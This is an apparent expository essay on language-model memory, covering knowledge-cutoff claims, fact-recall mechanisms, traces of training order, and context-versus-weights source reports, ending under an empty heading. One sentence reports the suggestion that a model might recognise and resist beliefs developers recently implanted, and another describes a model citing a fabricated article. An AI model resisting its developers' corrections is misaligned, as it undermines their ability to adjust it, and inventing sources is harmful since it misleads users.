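Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the dates in a few fine-tuning examples determined the exact year a model gave as the current one, and could make its answer absurd. Pretraining had a smaller influence: OLMo2-1B still answered 2021 after fine-tuning on examples without any years. If a model judged its cutoff from what it knows, its answer should depend mainly on its pretraining data, and changing the dates in a few examples should make little difference.

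When a model states its own cutoff, it is probably also repeating a learned sentence, at least in the case of models such as GPT-OSS-120B. A correct answer is harder to interpret. GPT-4o gives October 2023, which matches both its declared cutoff and the cutoff implied by its accuracy, but this doesn't show whether GPT-4o worked out the date or OpenAI taught it.

Models' claims to know single facts seem to involve more judgement. In Qian and colleagues' study, GPT-4o got 83 per cent of the facts it claimed to know right, against 34 per cent of those it did not. The difference remained when the researchers compared facts from the same period, so GPT-4o was not just claiming to know everything before a memorised date. But a prompt can easily change these claims. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before the event, the share of answers it claimed to know fell from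 39 to 1 per cent, while its accuracy barely changed.

Children who say they have always known a fact they just learned seem to make this mistake because of an inference about the fact or about themselves. GPT-OSS-120B could give September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff without any such inference, because it had learned that models answer the question that way.

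## Does recalling a fact from a model's weights bring back its source?

A person who remembers a news story may also remember the voice that read it. A language model might likewise recover something about the original document when it recalls a fact. Researchers have traced how models recall facts in some detail, and none of the steps they found requires information about the source, though most of these studies were not looking for it.

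### How a model recalls a fact

Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which of these vectors matter for recalling a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded its activations. They then added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which tended to make the model lose the answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run to see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

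Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLPs had a larger effect (6.6 points) than attention (1.6 points). Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes its name.

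In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the fact from there to the answer. They studied GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple".

In the early layers, MLPs enrich the vector for the subject's last token with information about the subject. The researchers checked this by converting the vector into a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". By the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs cut this share by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for switching off attention.

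Information about the relation, here "is owned by", then moves to the last token of the prompt. In the upper layers, attention uses this information to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject's vector. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in these layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent. In 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the output of attention in at least one layer already indicated the final answer.

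On this account, a model could recall a source only if the source were one of the subject's attributes. If texts about reality monitoring often mention Johnson and Raye, their names may become part of the enriched vector, and the model can extract them when asked "Who introduced it?" But those texts do not mention which page the model learned about reality monitoring from, so the model has no matching attribute to extract when asked for that page.

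Meng and colleagues' editing experiments suggest that recall doesn't require a source document. They calculated a small change to one MLP's weights that would make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test of such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2 per cent of the time before editing and 99.8 per cent afterwards. An edited model can therefore produce a statement that appears nowhere in its training data.

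### No single place for a fact

Later work kept the outline of this account but weakened the idea that each fact has one location. Geva and colleagues point out that Hase and others could change a fact by editing weights far from where tracing had located it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs are central to recall in GPT-type models, while Qwen-based models rely more on attention. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the three steps as the standard picture, but notes evidence that several mechanisms contribute and their effects add up.

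*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested 230 facts in six formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, at 105 points during the training of OLMo-3-7B. If a model kept each fact in one store, a fact it could recall in one format should also be available in any other format it had mastered, but it was not in 47.9 per cent of the cases that could be tested.

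The researchers also searched other models for small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In one set of results, removing such a set lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89 per cent, but lowered it by no more than 8 per cent on the same fact in other formats or on other facts. So a model seems to have no single entry for "Paris is the capital of France" to which training could attach a source.

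### Facts that a question fails to reach

A model that cannot name a source may still have learned the reference, because recall depends on format. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning from retrieval by teaching the capitals of fictional countries to two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model. One copy first saw 1,000 capitals only in statements such as "The capital of A is B". The other saw the same capitals in statements and four other forms, including questions and short dialogues. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from statements alone.

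Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly for over 99 per cent of the new facts tested. The copy trained only on statements got 0.0 per cent right with "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had seen in training, while the other copy got 97.7 per cent. Four times as much training on the new facts did not help the copy trained only on statements.

Yet that copy had learned the capitals. When the researchers replaced its activation just before the answer with the one from the statement form, its accuracy rose from 0.0 to 96.3 per cent. An activation from a prompt about a different country raised it to 95.1 per cent. That activation cannot have supplied the correct capital, so it must have changed how the model retrieved the capital.

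Jang and colleagues did not test references, but the same thing could happen with them. A model that learned "Johnson and Raye, 1981" from reference lists might fail to produce it when a user asks "Where does this idea come from?" Failure to name a source is therefore weak evidence that the weights lack the reference. The experiment also gives no reason to think that the weights record the learning itself, because the hidden answers had all appeared in the training text. The effect may be smaller in other models, since Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60.3 per cent right on the list form without any help.

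### Two documents, one matrix

A small calculation shows how a memory can keep a fact but lose its sources. Meng and colleagues treated part of an MLP as a linear associative memory, a design that dates to work by Kohonen and by Anderson in 1972. Such a memory is a matrix W, a grid of numbers that stores pairs of vectors. Each pair has a key k, which represents a question, and a value v, which represents its answer.

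To store a key k with its value v, the memory multiplies every entry of v by every entry of k and adds the resulting matrix, v kᵀ, to the matrix W. To look up a value, it multiplies W by the key. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) gives an example in which the key has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the value fills one column of the matrix.

Suppose k stands for "Who introduced reality monitoring?" and v for "Johnson and Raye", and that k has length one. Two documents state this fact. Document A writes it with strength 1 and document B with strength 2:

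W = 1 · v kᵀ + 2 · v kᵀ = 3 · v kᵀ

Multiplying W by k gives 3v, which is the right answer. But W would still be 3 · v kᵀ if A had written with strength 2 and B with strength 1, or if a single document had written with strength 3. Nobody can tell from W which document contributed more, or whether more than one did.

Ordinary training also adds up such products. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, show that a linear layer trained by gradient descent ends up with the weights

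W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜ xₜᵀ

Here W₀ is the matrix before training, xₜ is the layer's input at training example t, and eₜ is the error signal, the correction that training applied to the layer's output. The layer's output can therefore be calculated by comparing a new input with every past input and adding up the past corrections, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Irie and colleagues note that in this form the layer forgets nothing. But the calculation requires a list of every xₜ and eₜ, and an ordinary model keeps only the sum of their products. They also note that a finished matrix can be split into such products in more than one way.

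Some experimental networks keep a separate record of each training example. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) describes one that stores a new key and value for every example, so it grows at each training step. To limit this growth, the paper also tests a version that adds a pair only when an input differs enough from earlier ones. That version merges similar examples into shared weights, as ordinary networks do, and two documents stating the same fact might be merged this way.

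In real training, unlike in the example, the strengths also depend on order. Once a model predicts a fact well, the error is small, so another document stating the fact changes the weights very little. An update called the delta rule writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one. If A had already stored v in full, B would write nothing and leave no trace in W.

### Adding a source to each write

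Now let each document add a vector for itself, s_A or s_B, to the value it writes:

W = 1 · (v + s_A) kᵀ + 2 · (v + s_B) kᵀ

Multiplying by k now gives 3v + s_A + 2s_B, while the reverse split gives 3v + 2s_A + s_B, so the two histories can be told apart. If v, s_A and s_B all have length one and are at right angles to each other, the dot product of the answer with s_A is document A's strength.

Similar sources are harder to separate. Suppose the dot product of s_A and s_B is 0.8 instead of 0. The reading for A is 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, and the reading for B is 0.8 × 1 + 2 = 2.8. Solving the two equations still gives strengths of 1 and 2, but an error of 0.1 in the reading for A would shift A's estimated strength by 0.28. If s_A and s_B are identical, only the total of 3 can be recovered. In general, the strengths can be recovered when none of the three vectors is a combination of the others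 and the reader knows what each vector stands for.

Even then, the memory can lose track of who said what. Suppose A dates the idea to 1981 and B to 1993, each with strength 1. The memory returns

v₁₉₈₁ + v₁₉₉₃ + s_A + s_B

The sum would be the same if A had given 1993 and B 1981. It preserves both dates and both sources but not which source gave which date, as when a child remembers the animals and the backgrounds but not which animal went with which background.

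To keep each fact paired with its source, the memory has to multiply the two instead of adding them. Psychologists proposed such a memory for people, the "matrix model", in the 1980s. Dennis and Gibson's *Long Term Memory* describes each memory of a word pair in this model as a three-way product of the two words and a vector for the context. In the example, a cue that combines the question with document A's context returns only 1981. A cue equally similar to every context returns a blend of all the answers, which represents general knowledge in the model. The memories are superimposed, and without the right cue "their individual identities are lost" (Humphreys and colleagues, 1989, quoted in Arnould's *Matrix model*).

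People can use context in roughly this way. Dennis and Gibson describe an experiment in which participants thought of synonyms for some words and, a week later, read a passage containing some of those words and some others. They could then recognise the words from whichever task the experimenter named. When they rated how familiar the words were in general, their ratings depended only on how common the words were. The matrix model explains both results with a single memory store and different cues.

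Keeping sources apart takes up space, however. According to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), the largest number of pairs p that a memory with vectors of length d can hold roughly satisfies

p log p = d² / 2

For d = 1,000, or a million weights, this comes to about 46,500 pairs. If each combination of fact and document counted as a separate pair, a fact that appeared in 100 documents would take up 100 of those 46,500 instead of one.

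All of this illustrates a linear memory. It doesn't prove anything about whole transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because they have many layers and their MLPs are not linear. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a network that recalls facts differently. The network stores all the answers about a subject in the subject's own vector and uses the relation to select one.

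The keys in a transformer also depend on the surrounding text. If a page names its author before stating a fact, attention can carry that name into the vectors the MLP uses to compute its key. Documents may therefore leave something like a source vector without anyone adding one. Researchers have looked for such traces of training order and have added document identifiers, but the three steps of recall do not require either.

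### Tracing a fact from outside

People with access to a model's training data can often trace a fact to its source, which they can't do from its weights alone. The simplest method is to search the data for text that states the fact. But a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "Buffalo", and a search for "Buffalo" also returns sentences about the city.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by preparing the data before training. They divided English Wikipedia into 10.5 million chunks and used programs to mark about 400 million mentions of people, places and other entities, including indirect ones such as "the team". They then trained 12 small models on the chunks. For any entity, they can list every chunk that mentions it and the training step at which a model received that chunk.

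Even when the researchers retrieved many chunks per entity, over 97 per cent of the chunks mentioned the right entity, compared with 84 per cent for a search for exact names and 27 per cent for a search that ignored capital letters and included alternative names. The number of chunks in the index that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted the models' accuracy better than the number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page. But between checkpoints, models forgot some facts that had appeared over a thousand times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

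Such a list shows where a fact appears, but not which chunk the model learned it from. Influence estimates address this by estimating how an answer would change if a document had been left out of training. In the linear memory, leaving out document A reduces the answer from 3v to 2v, whereas under the reverse split it reduces the answer to v. A researcher who kept a record of the writes can therefore distinguish two histories that produce the same finished matrix.

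Retraining a large model without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate the effect of removing a document, often by comparing how different texts would change the weights. *NanoKnow* (2026) cites work from 2022 onwards on tracing facts to training data. Irie and colleagues avoided the approximation for individual layers of small networks by storing every training input, but the storage needed grows with the training data. An influential document may also not be a source in the ordinary sense, since a text could make an answer more likely without stating it.

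Without the training data, even outsiders with specialised methods have trouble telling whether a model was trained on a particular text. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard tests for this often do little better than guessing.

None of these methods gives the model itself access to its sources. Gottesman and colleagues never showed their models the entity marks, and the index and the records needed for influence estimates are stored outside the weights. A developer could let a model search its own training data, but the results would be in its context. The model could use them like any other document to report where a fact appears, without recalling anything about how it learned the fact.

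### Is this source amnesia?

Some writers already apply the psychological term "source amnesia" to language models. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* uses it for a case in which LLaMA-2, a model from Meta, answered a question, then cited a fake article when asked for its source and even summarised it. The outcome looks similar to what Schacter and colleagues saw in their patients, who remembered new facts but not where they had learned them.

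The term fits less well as an explanation, because amnesia means losing or failing to form a memory that a person could otherwise have had. The four-year-olds in Riggins's study saw who was teaching them, and older children could often name the teacher a week later, so the younger children had a source they could have remembered.

A model has no comparable experience of a lesson. Training changes its weights, and a single change usually combines many unrelated texts. Even Gottesman and colleagues' small models processed over 32,000 tokens per step. The training objective does not require the model to remember which text taught it a fact, so a model that cannot recall the source may never have stored it, rather than having forgotten it.

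Ordinary general knowledge may be a better comparison, since adults also go from remembering a lesson to just knowing the fact. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) describes the idea that repeated events may come to be represented without their context, which is roughly what happens when two documents add to the same matrix. The comparison works less well for rare facts. Someone who heard a fact only once can often remember the occasion, while a model may learn a fact from a handful of documents without storing any occasion.

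People with developmental amnesia are an even closer comparison. They have severely impaired memory for events but can learn facts normally (*A consequence of failed sequential learning*, 2026). One proposal is that only memory for events depends fully on the hippocampus, so facts can accumulate without it. These people can therefore acquire general knowledge while remembering very little about how they learned it. But they still attended the lessons, and a classmate with an intact hippocampus could remember who the teacher was.

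## Does training leave a trace of when a fact was learned?

A language model might carry some trace of when it learned a fact, even if it has no record of which document the fact came from. Each round of training changes weights that earlier rounds had set, so older and newer knowledge could leave different patterns in the model's activations. To look for such patterns in a model whose learning order was known, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, taught a model six sets of facts one after another. Its activations reflected the order, but they mostly followed how recently and how thoroughly the model had trained on each name.

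### Six lessons in a known order

The researchers used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, and facts about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with an invented one, such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They divided the people into six groups of about 2,600 and fine-tuned the model on one group at a time. Each stage lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and taught four facts per person, such as when sjdhf was born.

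After the last stage, they asked a kind of question the model had not met in fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations. Averaging these over all the names in a group gave six vectors, c₁ to c₆. The difference between the first and the last defines a direction, and each group has a position along it:

position of group s = cₛ · (c₆ − c₁) / |c₆ − c₁|

The six groups fell along this direction in the order of training. Groups 1 and 6 must lie apart because they define the direction, but the formula does not require the other four to fall in order between them. The researchers averaged the difference over two training runs, and the groups from two further runs with new names also fell in order along the direction. Even a direction based only on groups 5 and 6 put the earlier groups in the right order, but directions based on groups 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, put a few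 neighbouring groups out of order.

Averages can line up neatly while the individual names overlap, and here they overlapped a lot. To see how much a single name gives away, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. For an activation x, a probe calculates

probability of the later group = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

The classifier learned the weights w and the constant b from 80 per cent of the names in two groups. On the remaining names, it told the first group from the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the older ones. For example, groups 1 and 2 were harder to tell apart than groups 5 and 6.

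Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the researchers mixed all the groups from the start, used a model without fine-tuning, or shuffled the probe's labels. They found the same trace in three Qwen2.5 models and in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was about 85 per cent. It also appeared when the model saw each example only once. All these replications come from the same team and use similar artificial data.

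### Recent, repeated or first learned?

A position near the "late" end could mean that a name first appeared late in training or that it last appeared late. To distinguish between these, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the six groups, as a seventh stage. That group moved to the most recent end, which shouldn't have happened if the direction recorded when names first appeared. Sometimes the groups that had originally followed it moved too, and their order reversed.

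More training had a similar effect. When one stage lasted 15 epochs instead of five, its group moved further towards the recent end. The groups stayed in order, but the researchers expect that a large enough difference in training could put an early group after a later one. So a name's position does not show whether the model was trained on it recently or just for longer.

Recency doesn't explain everything either. In another experiment, the researchers added 30 epochs of training on all six groups shuffled together, so that the model had seen every name equally recently. The average activations still lay in their original order. The probe's accuracy on the first and last groups fell from over 90 per cent to about 63, mostly in the first few epochs, and then stayed almost level. With more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", it fell from about 80 per cent to 60. Training may have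 left the difference in place because removing it would not have improved the model's predictions.

The direction that separates names in the model's training data from unfamiliar names also puts the six groups in training order. The trace may therefore be a finer version of the signal models use to detect known names, or both may reflect something like confidence.

### Names and single facts

All these results concern names. The probe's high accuracy shows that activations carry information about when the model trained on the name "sjdhf", but it doesn't show whether they also carry information about when the model learned sjdhf's date of birth.

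To test single facts, the researchers included every person in both training stages but taught the model different facts about them in each. In the first stage, for example, the model might learn when sjdhf was born, and in the second, where sjdhf lived. The name alone no longer indicated the stage, so the probe had to identify the stage in which the model had trained on a particular question. The probe's accuracy was only about 60 per cent.

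The comparison with 90 per cent is a little unfair, because that figure is for the first and last of six stages. But a model trained on two separate groups of people could learn to report a name's stage with about 80 per cent accuracy, so single questions do seem to leave a weaker trace. That trace also vanished after mixed training, while some of the trace of names survived.

This seriously limits any comparison with source memory. A person may know that she met Anna at university but have no idea when Anna told her about a new job. Riggins's task required children to remember how they learned each fact, because they had to connect it with the person who taught it.

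### Is the probe reading confidence?

If a model predicts recently trained material better, a probe could succeed by reading how well the model is predicting, without any information about time. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a short post about the same Llama model, gives this idea some support. It fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the score the model had given the correct token one step earlier. In the second half of the model, except for the last layer, the map explained over 60 per cent of the variation in that score. A model that has just trained on "sjdhf" presumably predicts the end of that name better, and a probe could detect this.

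Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested explanations of this kind. They measured six properties of each activation vector, such as its length and largest value, and seven properties of the model's scores for the next token, such as how evenly it spread probability over the possible tokens. They discarded examples until each combination of the six vector properties was equally common in the early and late groups, then trained new probes on the rest. They repeated this separately for the seven score properties. If the probes had depended on these properties, their accuracy should have dropped towards 50 per cent.

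The new probes were likely to lose some accuracy anyway because they had fewer examples to learn from, so the researchers compared them with probes trained on equally small random samples. Balancing either set of properties made a noticeable difference at only two of the last ten token positions. Balancing how well the model had predicted earlier tokens, the closest test of the objection, had almost no effect. Balancing the confidence and variety of the text the model would write next lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most of the positions.

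These controls make it unlikely that confidence explains the whole effect. They do not rule it out, because the researchers balanced each set of properties separately and a probe could still combine the remaining differences. Nobody knows yet what the direction represents.

Other researchers now treat training order as a possible confound in their probe results. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of whether models believe false facts implanted by fine-tuning, also implanted true facts. The probes classed these as true, so they could not simply have been detecting recent training.

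### Order in ordinary pretraining

Results from fine-tuning on one group of invented names after another may not carry over to pretraining, because developers usually shuffle pretraining text on every subject. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe that recognised text a very small model had memorised in pretraining did no better than chance on text the model had memorised through fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated pretraining text weakens the traces of fine-tuning on a narrow subject.

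Pretraining leaves some trace of the order in which a model saw its data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, studied the open models Pythia and OLMo, whose training order is public. They took up to a million short passages from the training data and compared the probability a model gave each passage with the passage's place in the training order. Later passages tended to be more probable, but the correlation was only between 0.001 and 0.1. A trend this weak is almost no help in dating a single passage, though it is unmistakable over hundreds of thousands of them.

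Using the list of training examples, Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that most of about 40 fine-tuned models descended from a particular original model. They also found strong evidence that one widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different version of the data from the one named in its documentation. The model's weights held information about its training that its developers had apparently recorded wrongly, but recovering that information required knowing the training order.

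The probability a model assigns to a passage is still a poor guide to when the model saw it in training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training and inserted documents at known points. They chose each document by coin flip from a pair of similar ones. They then compared the resulting model with the released OLMo model, which had trained on the same data without the insertions.

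Among 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new and appeared once, its tokens became about 2 per cent more probable than those of its partner. The effect was clear on average, but a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unseen documents detected only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. Like the 60 per cent accuracy on single questions, this suggests that one exposure leaves very little detectable trace.

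At the end of training, documents inserted early were almost as easy to detect as those inserted late. It looked as though the model had forgotten nothing, but checkpoints saved during training showed that two opposite effects had nearly cancelled out. The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, fell steadily to zero. Early documents left a strong trace that later training mostly overwrote, and late documents left a weak one that mostly survived:

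early: 0.084 × 0.21 ≈ 0.018

late: 0.022 × 0.82 ≈ 0.018

The first number in each line is the rise in log-probability per token soon after the model trained on the document, and the second is the share of that rise remaining at the end. An old document and a new one can therefore end up with the same strength. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a constant learning rate, which may partly explain why their groups lined up so neatly. A probe might still separate documents that Banaei and colleagues could not, because activations hold more information than a single probability.

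Repetition makes strength even harder to interpret. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, so 32 exposures raised the log-probability about 31 times as much as one. Training on some physics and computer science papers also made others from the same online archive more probable, even though the researchers never inserted them. The increase was 0.042 per token, nearly twice the extra effect of training on a particular paper once (0.023). Without a comparison to similar papers left out of training, an observer could easily conclude that the model had trained on a paper when it had not.

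Training order has a more visible effect when it is chronological. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained a model on web pages collected from 2018 to 2025, in order of collection. They asked it about facts that change, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year, with up to four answers to choose from. It correctly answered 38.6 per cent of the questions about 2024 and 32.4 per cent of those about 2020. A similar model trained on pages from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled order did little better than chance on questions about 2024.

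This shows that training order affects what a model knows, but the model may still be unable to tell when it learned something. With shuffled data, an article from 2012 may come after one from 2022, so a model could not date an article or the events in it from the training order, even if it knew that order exactly.

### Reading the trace and reporting it

A probe is separate from the model, so its success doesn't show that the model can use the trace. To test whether it can, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on two groups of names. They then fine-tuned it to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B, using the correct answers for 80 per cent of the names. On the remaining names, it was right 79.8 per cent of the time.

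The model could not have memorised the answers for these names, so it must have used a trace left by earlier training. But it could do this only after being given about 12,800 other names with the right answers. It is still unclear whether models ever use this information without such examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that if they do, a model might recognise and resist beliefs that developers had recently implanted.

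Probes can also read other information inside a model long before the model can report it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected a signal into a large model's activations, then tested whether a probe and the model itself could identify where the signal was. Early in pretraining, the probe was 98.3 per cent accurate, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1 per cent. By the end of pretraining, the model reached 89.6 per cent without any special fine-tuning. Models can therefore sometimes learn to report an internal signal during ordinary training, though nobody has shown this for training order.

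Storing facts in a model's weights may not be enough for it to track when they were true, even when its developers want it to. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, trained small sets of added weights on facts that later changed, such as a user's preferences, and supplied the current time with each question. They tested the model on 62 pairs of questions, each with one question dated before a change and one dated after it. They tried two ways of supplying the time, and the model answered none of the pairs correctly with either. It answered all 62 correctly when given four dated records in its context.

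### Distance without a calendar

Tang and colleagues found that children were better at saying which of two things they had learned longer ago than at saying which they had learned before today. The trace in Llama's activations suits the first kind of question because it orders names from older to newer but contains no dates. A closer equivalent of the children's task would give the model two names and ask which it learned longer ago.

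The trace also becomes less precise with age, as shown by the probe's trouble telling old neighbouring groups apart. Young children's sense of how long ago something happened likewise becomes less precise for events more than a few months old.

A child needs outside knowledge, such as that Halloween masks belong to October, to turn a sense of how long ago something happened into a date or time of year. The model that answered "A" or "B" got equivalent knowledge from its labelled examples. It had only two stages to tell apart, so it needed only one dividing point between older and newer names. Its success therefore does not show that it could place a fact among many stages or in a particular month.

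Children and the model differ in whether repetition makes information seem more recent. "How long have you known this?" is about when someone first learned something, so reviewing a lesson should not change the answer. In the model, five more rounds of training on a group of names moved that group to the recent end. Children who had been reminded of certain holidays did not judge them to be more recent, although a reminder is much weaker than the extra training.

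This difference could produce opposite mistakes. Common facts recur throughout pretraining, so they usually last appear near the end. Anyone who used the trace to date such a fact would probably conclude that the model had learned it recently, whereas young children tend to say they have always known a fact they have just learned.

Children can also use their sense of how long ago they learned something without special training, but there is no evidence that models use the training-order trace when they answer ordinary questions. The children in Tang and colleagues' experiments dated single facts and skills, so the comparable model result is the probe's 60 per cent accuracy on single questions, which fell to chance after mixed training.

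## Can a model tell apart what it read, what it knew and what it said?

Training leaves only a faint trace of when a model learned a fact, but within a conversation the model has much more evidence of where information came from, because the document, the question and its own earlier replies are usually all still in its context. Suppose a user supplies a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo, asks for the capital, and then asks where the answer came from. The model has to tell what it read from what it already knew. If the user asks a few turns later who first mentioned Tokyo, the model also has to tell its own words from the user's.

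### When a document contradicts the weights

Yu and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and recorded whether they answered "Warsaw" from their weights or "London" from the context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment with 31 models from four families, using 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. The models gave the memorised capital about 30 per cent of the time on average. For other kinds of fact, the figure ranged from 7 per cent for company headquarters to 58 per cent for official languages.

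Larger models tended to rely more on their weights, partly because they had learned more facts. When the prompt contained no false statement, the smallest Pythia model answered 13 per cent of questions correctly and the largest 53 per cent. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, that name did not conflict with a correct answer they could have given.

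Yu and colleagues also found that 17 of the 31 models kept to their memorised answer more often for countries that people mention a lot. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern.

Small changes to the prompt mattered more than size or fame. In Qwen3-14B, the share of memorised answers differed by 95 percentage points between the question above and a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of". In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of context-based answers from 29 to 93 per cent. The same kind of filler lowered that share by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral models.

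The prompts did not specify which source should take priority, so neither answer was a mistake. But the results mean that a model cannot report its sources correctly by applying a general rule, such as assuming that it always follows documents. It needs information about how it arrived at each answer.

### Three ways to answer "Where did that come from?"

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, investigated whether models have such information and use it. They considered three hypotheses:

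- The model rereads the document when asked about the source, and checks whether the answer is there.
- The model judges whether the answer agrees with what it knows from its weights.
- The model reads a trace that it left in its key-value cache while answering.

The researchers tested four open models, OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on up to 155 facts about topics such as capitals, chemical symbols and painters. Each model read a one-sentence document and then answered a question. The researchers instructed the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted their own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. They then asked whether the answer had come from "context" or "knowledge".

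| Document | Answer | Expected source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which both the answer and the source report were as expected. They kept 92 to 100 per cent of runs in most conditions, but 81 to 82 per cent when OLMo-3-7B had a document about a different country, mainly because the model often refused to answer. The filter ensured that any change in a report came from the experiment. The results below therefore describe what happens to reports that started out as expected, not how often models report their sources correctly.

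When a model processes a question, the question's tokens attend to the document before it, so the vectors stored in the key-value cache for "What is the capital of France?" are different after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow. The experiments depend on this property, which lets researchers replace the document's vectors and keep those for the question and answer, or do the reverse, without changing the wording of the question or answer.

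### Changing the document, then changing the trace

The researchers let a model read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answer "Tokyo". Before asking where the answer came from, they deleted the document's vectors or replaced them with those of an irrelevant sentence. If the model reread the document to report the source, its report should have changed from "context" to "knowledge". This happened in 0 per cent of cases in all four models. The models had access to the replacement, because they could quote it whenever the researchers asked. Inserting "The capital of France is Paris" after a model had answered "Paris" from memory did not change its report either.

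They then took two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents. The model reported "context" in the run whose document stated the answer and "knowledge" in the run whose document was irrelevant. When they copied the vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other, the report changed to match the run the vectors came from. This happened in every eligible case, in both directions and in all four models. Copying from a run with the same kind of document never changed the report.

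The answer, "Paris", and the document were the same before and after the transplant, so the model could not have produced both reports by checking whether "Paris" agrees with its knowledge or by rereading the document. The report must depend on something the model computed while processing the question and answer. The results were almost as clear with paragraphs from Wikipedia, where 97.2 to 100 per cent of reports followed the transplant and at least 98.4 per cent of "context" reports stayed the same when the document was removed or replaced.

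These results show only what the report depends on when the user asks. Rereading or judging the answer could still have helped to form the trace earlier.

### Steering the report

A transplant copies everything in the cache for the question and answer, so Afendulev and colleagues looked for the part that matters. For each layer of the two smaller models, they averaged the difference between the value vectors after a supporting document and those after an irrelevant one:

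direction = average of (values with supporting document − values with irrelevant document)

They then added a multiple of this direction to the values of a finished question and answer, or subtracted it:

new value = old value ± α × direction

The researchers calculated the directions from some kinds of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested them on others, such as painters and inventors. At α = 3, adding or subtracting the direction reversed 98.9 to 100 per cent of reports, whatever the document. Random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1 per cent. At α = 1, the size of the average natural difference, the calculated directions reversed 0 to 43 per cent.

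Another experiment makes it less likely that steering at three times the natural strength exploits a weakness that plays no part in ordinary reports. The researchers worked out equivalent directions for the keys, then copied only the part of another run's keys and values that lay along the directions, at its natural size. This changed 97.9 per cent of reports in OLMo and 100 per cent in Qwen. When they copied everything except that part, only 1.1 and 0 per cent changed. That part made up 12 to 36 per cent of the squared difference between the two runs, depending on the model and whether one counts keys or values. A control part of roughly similar size had almost no such effect on reports.

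### Evidence that was available, or evidence that was used?

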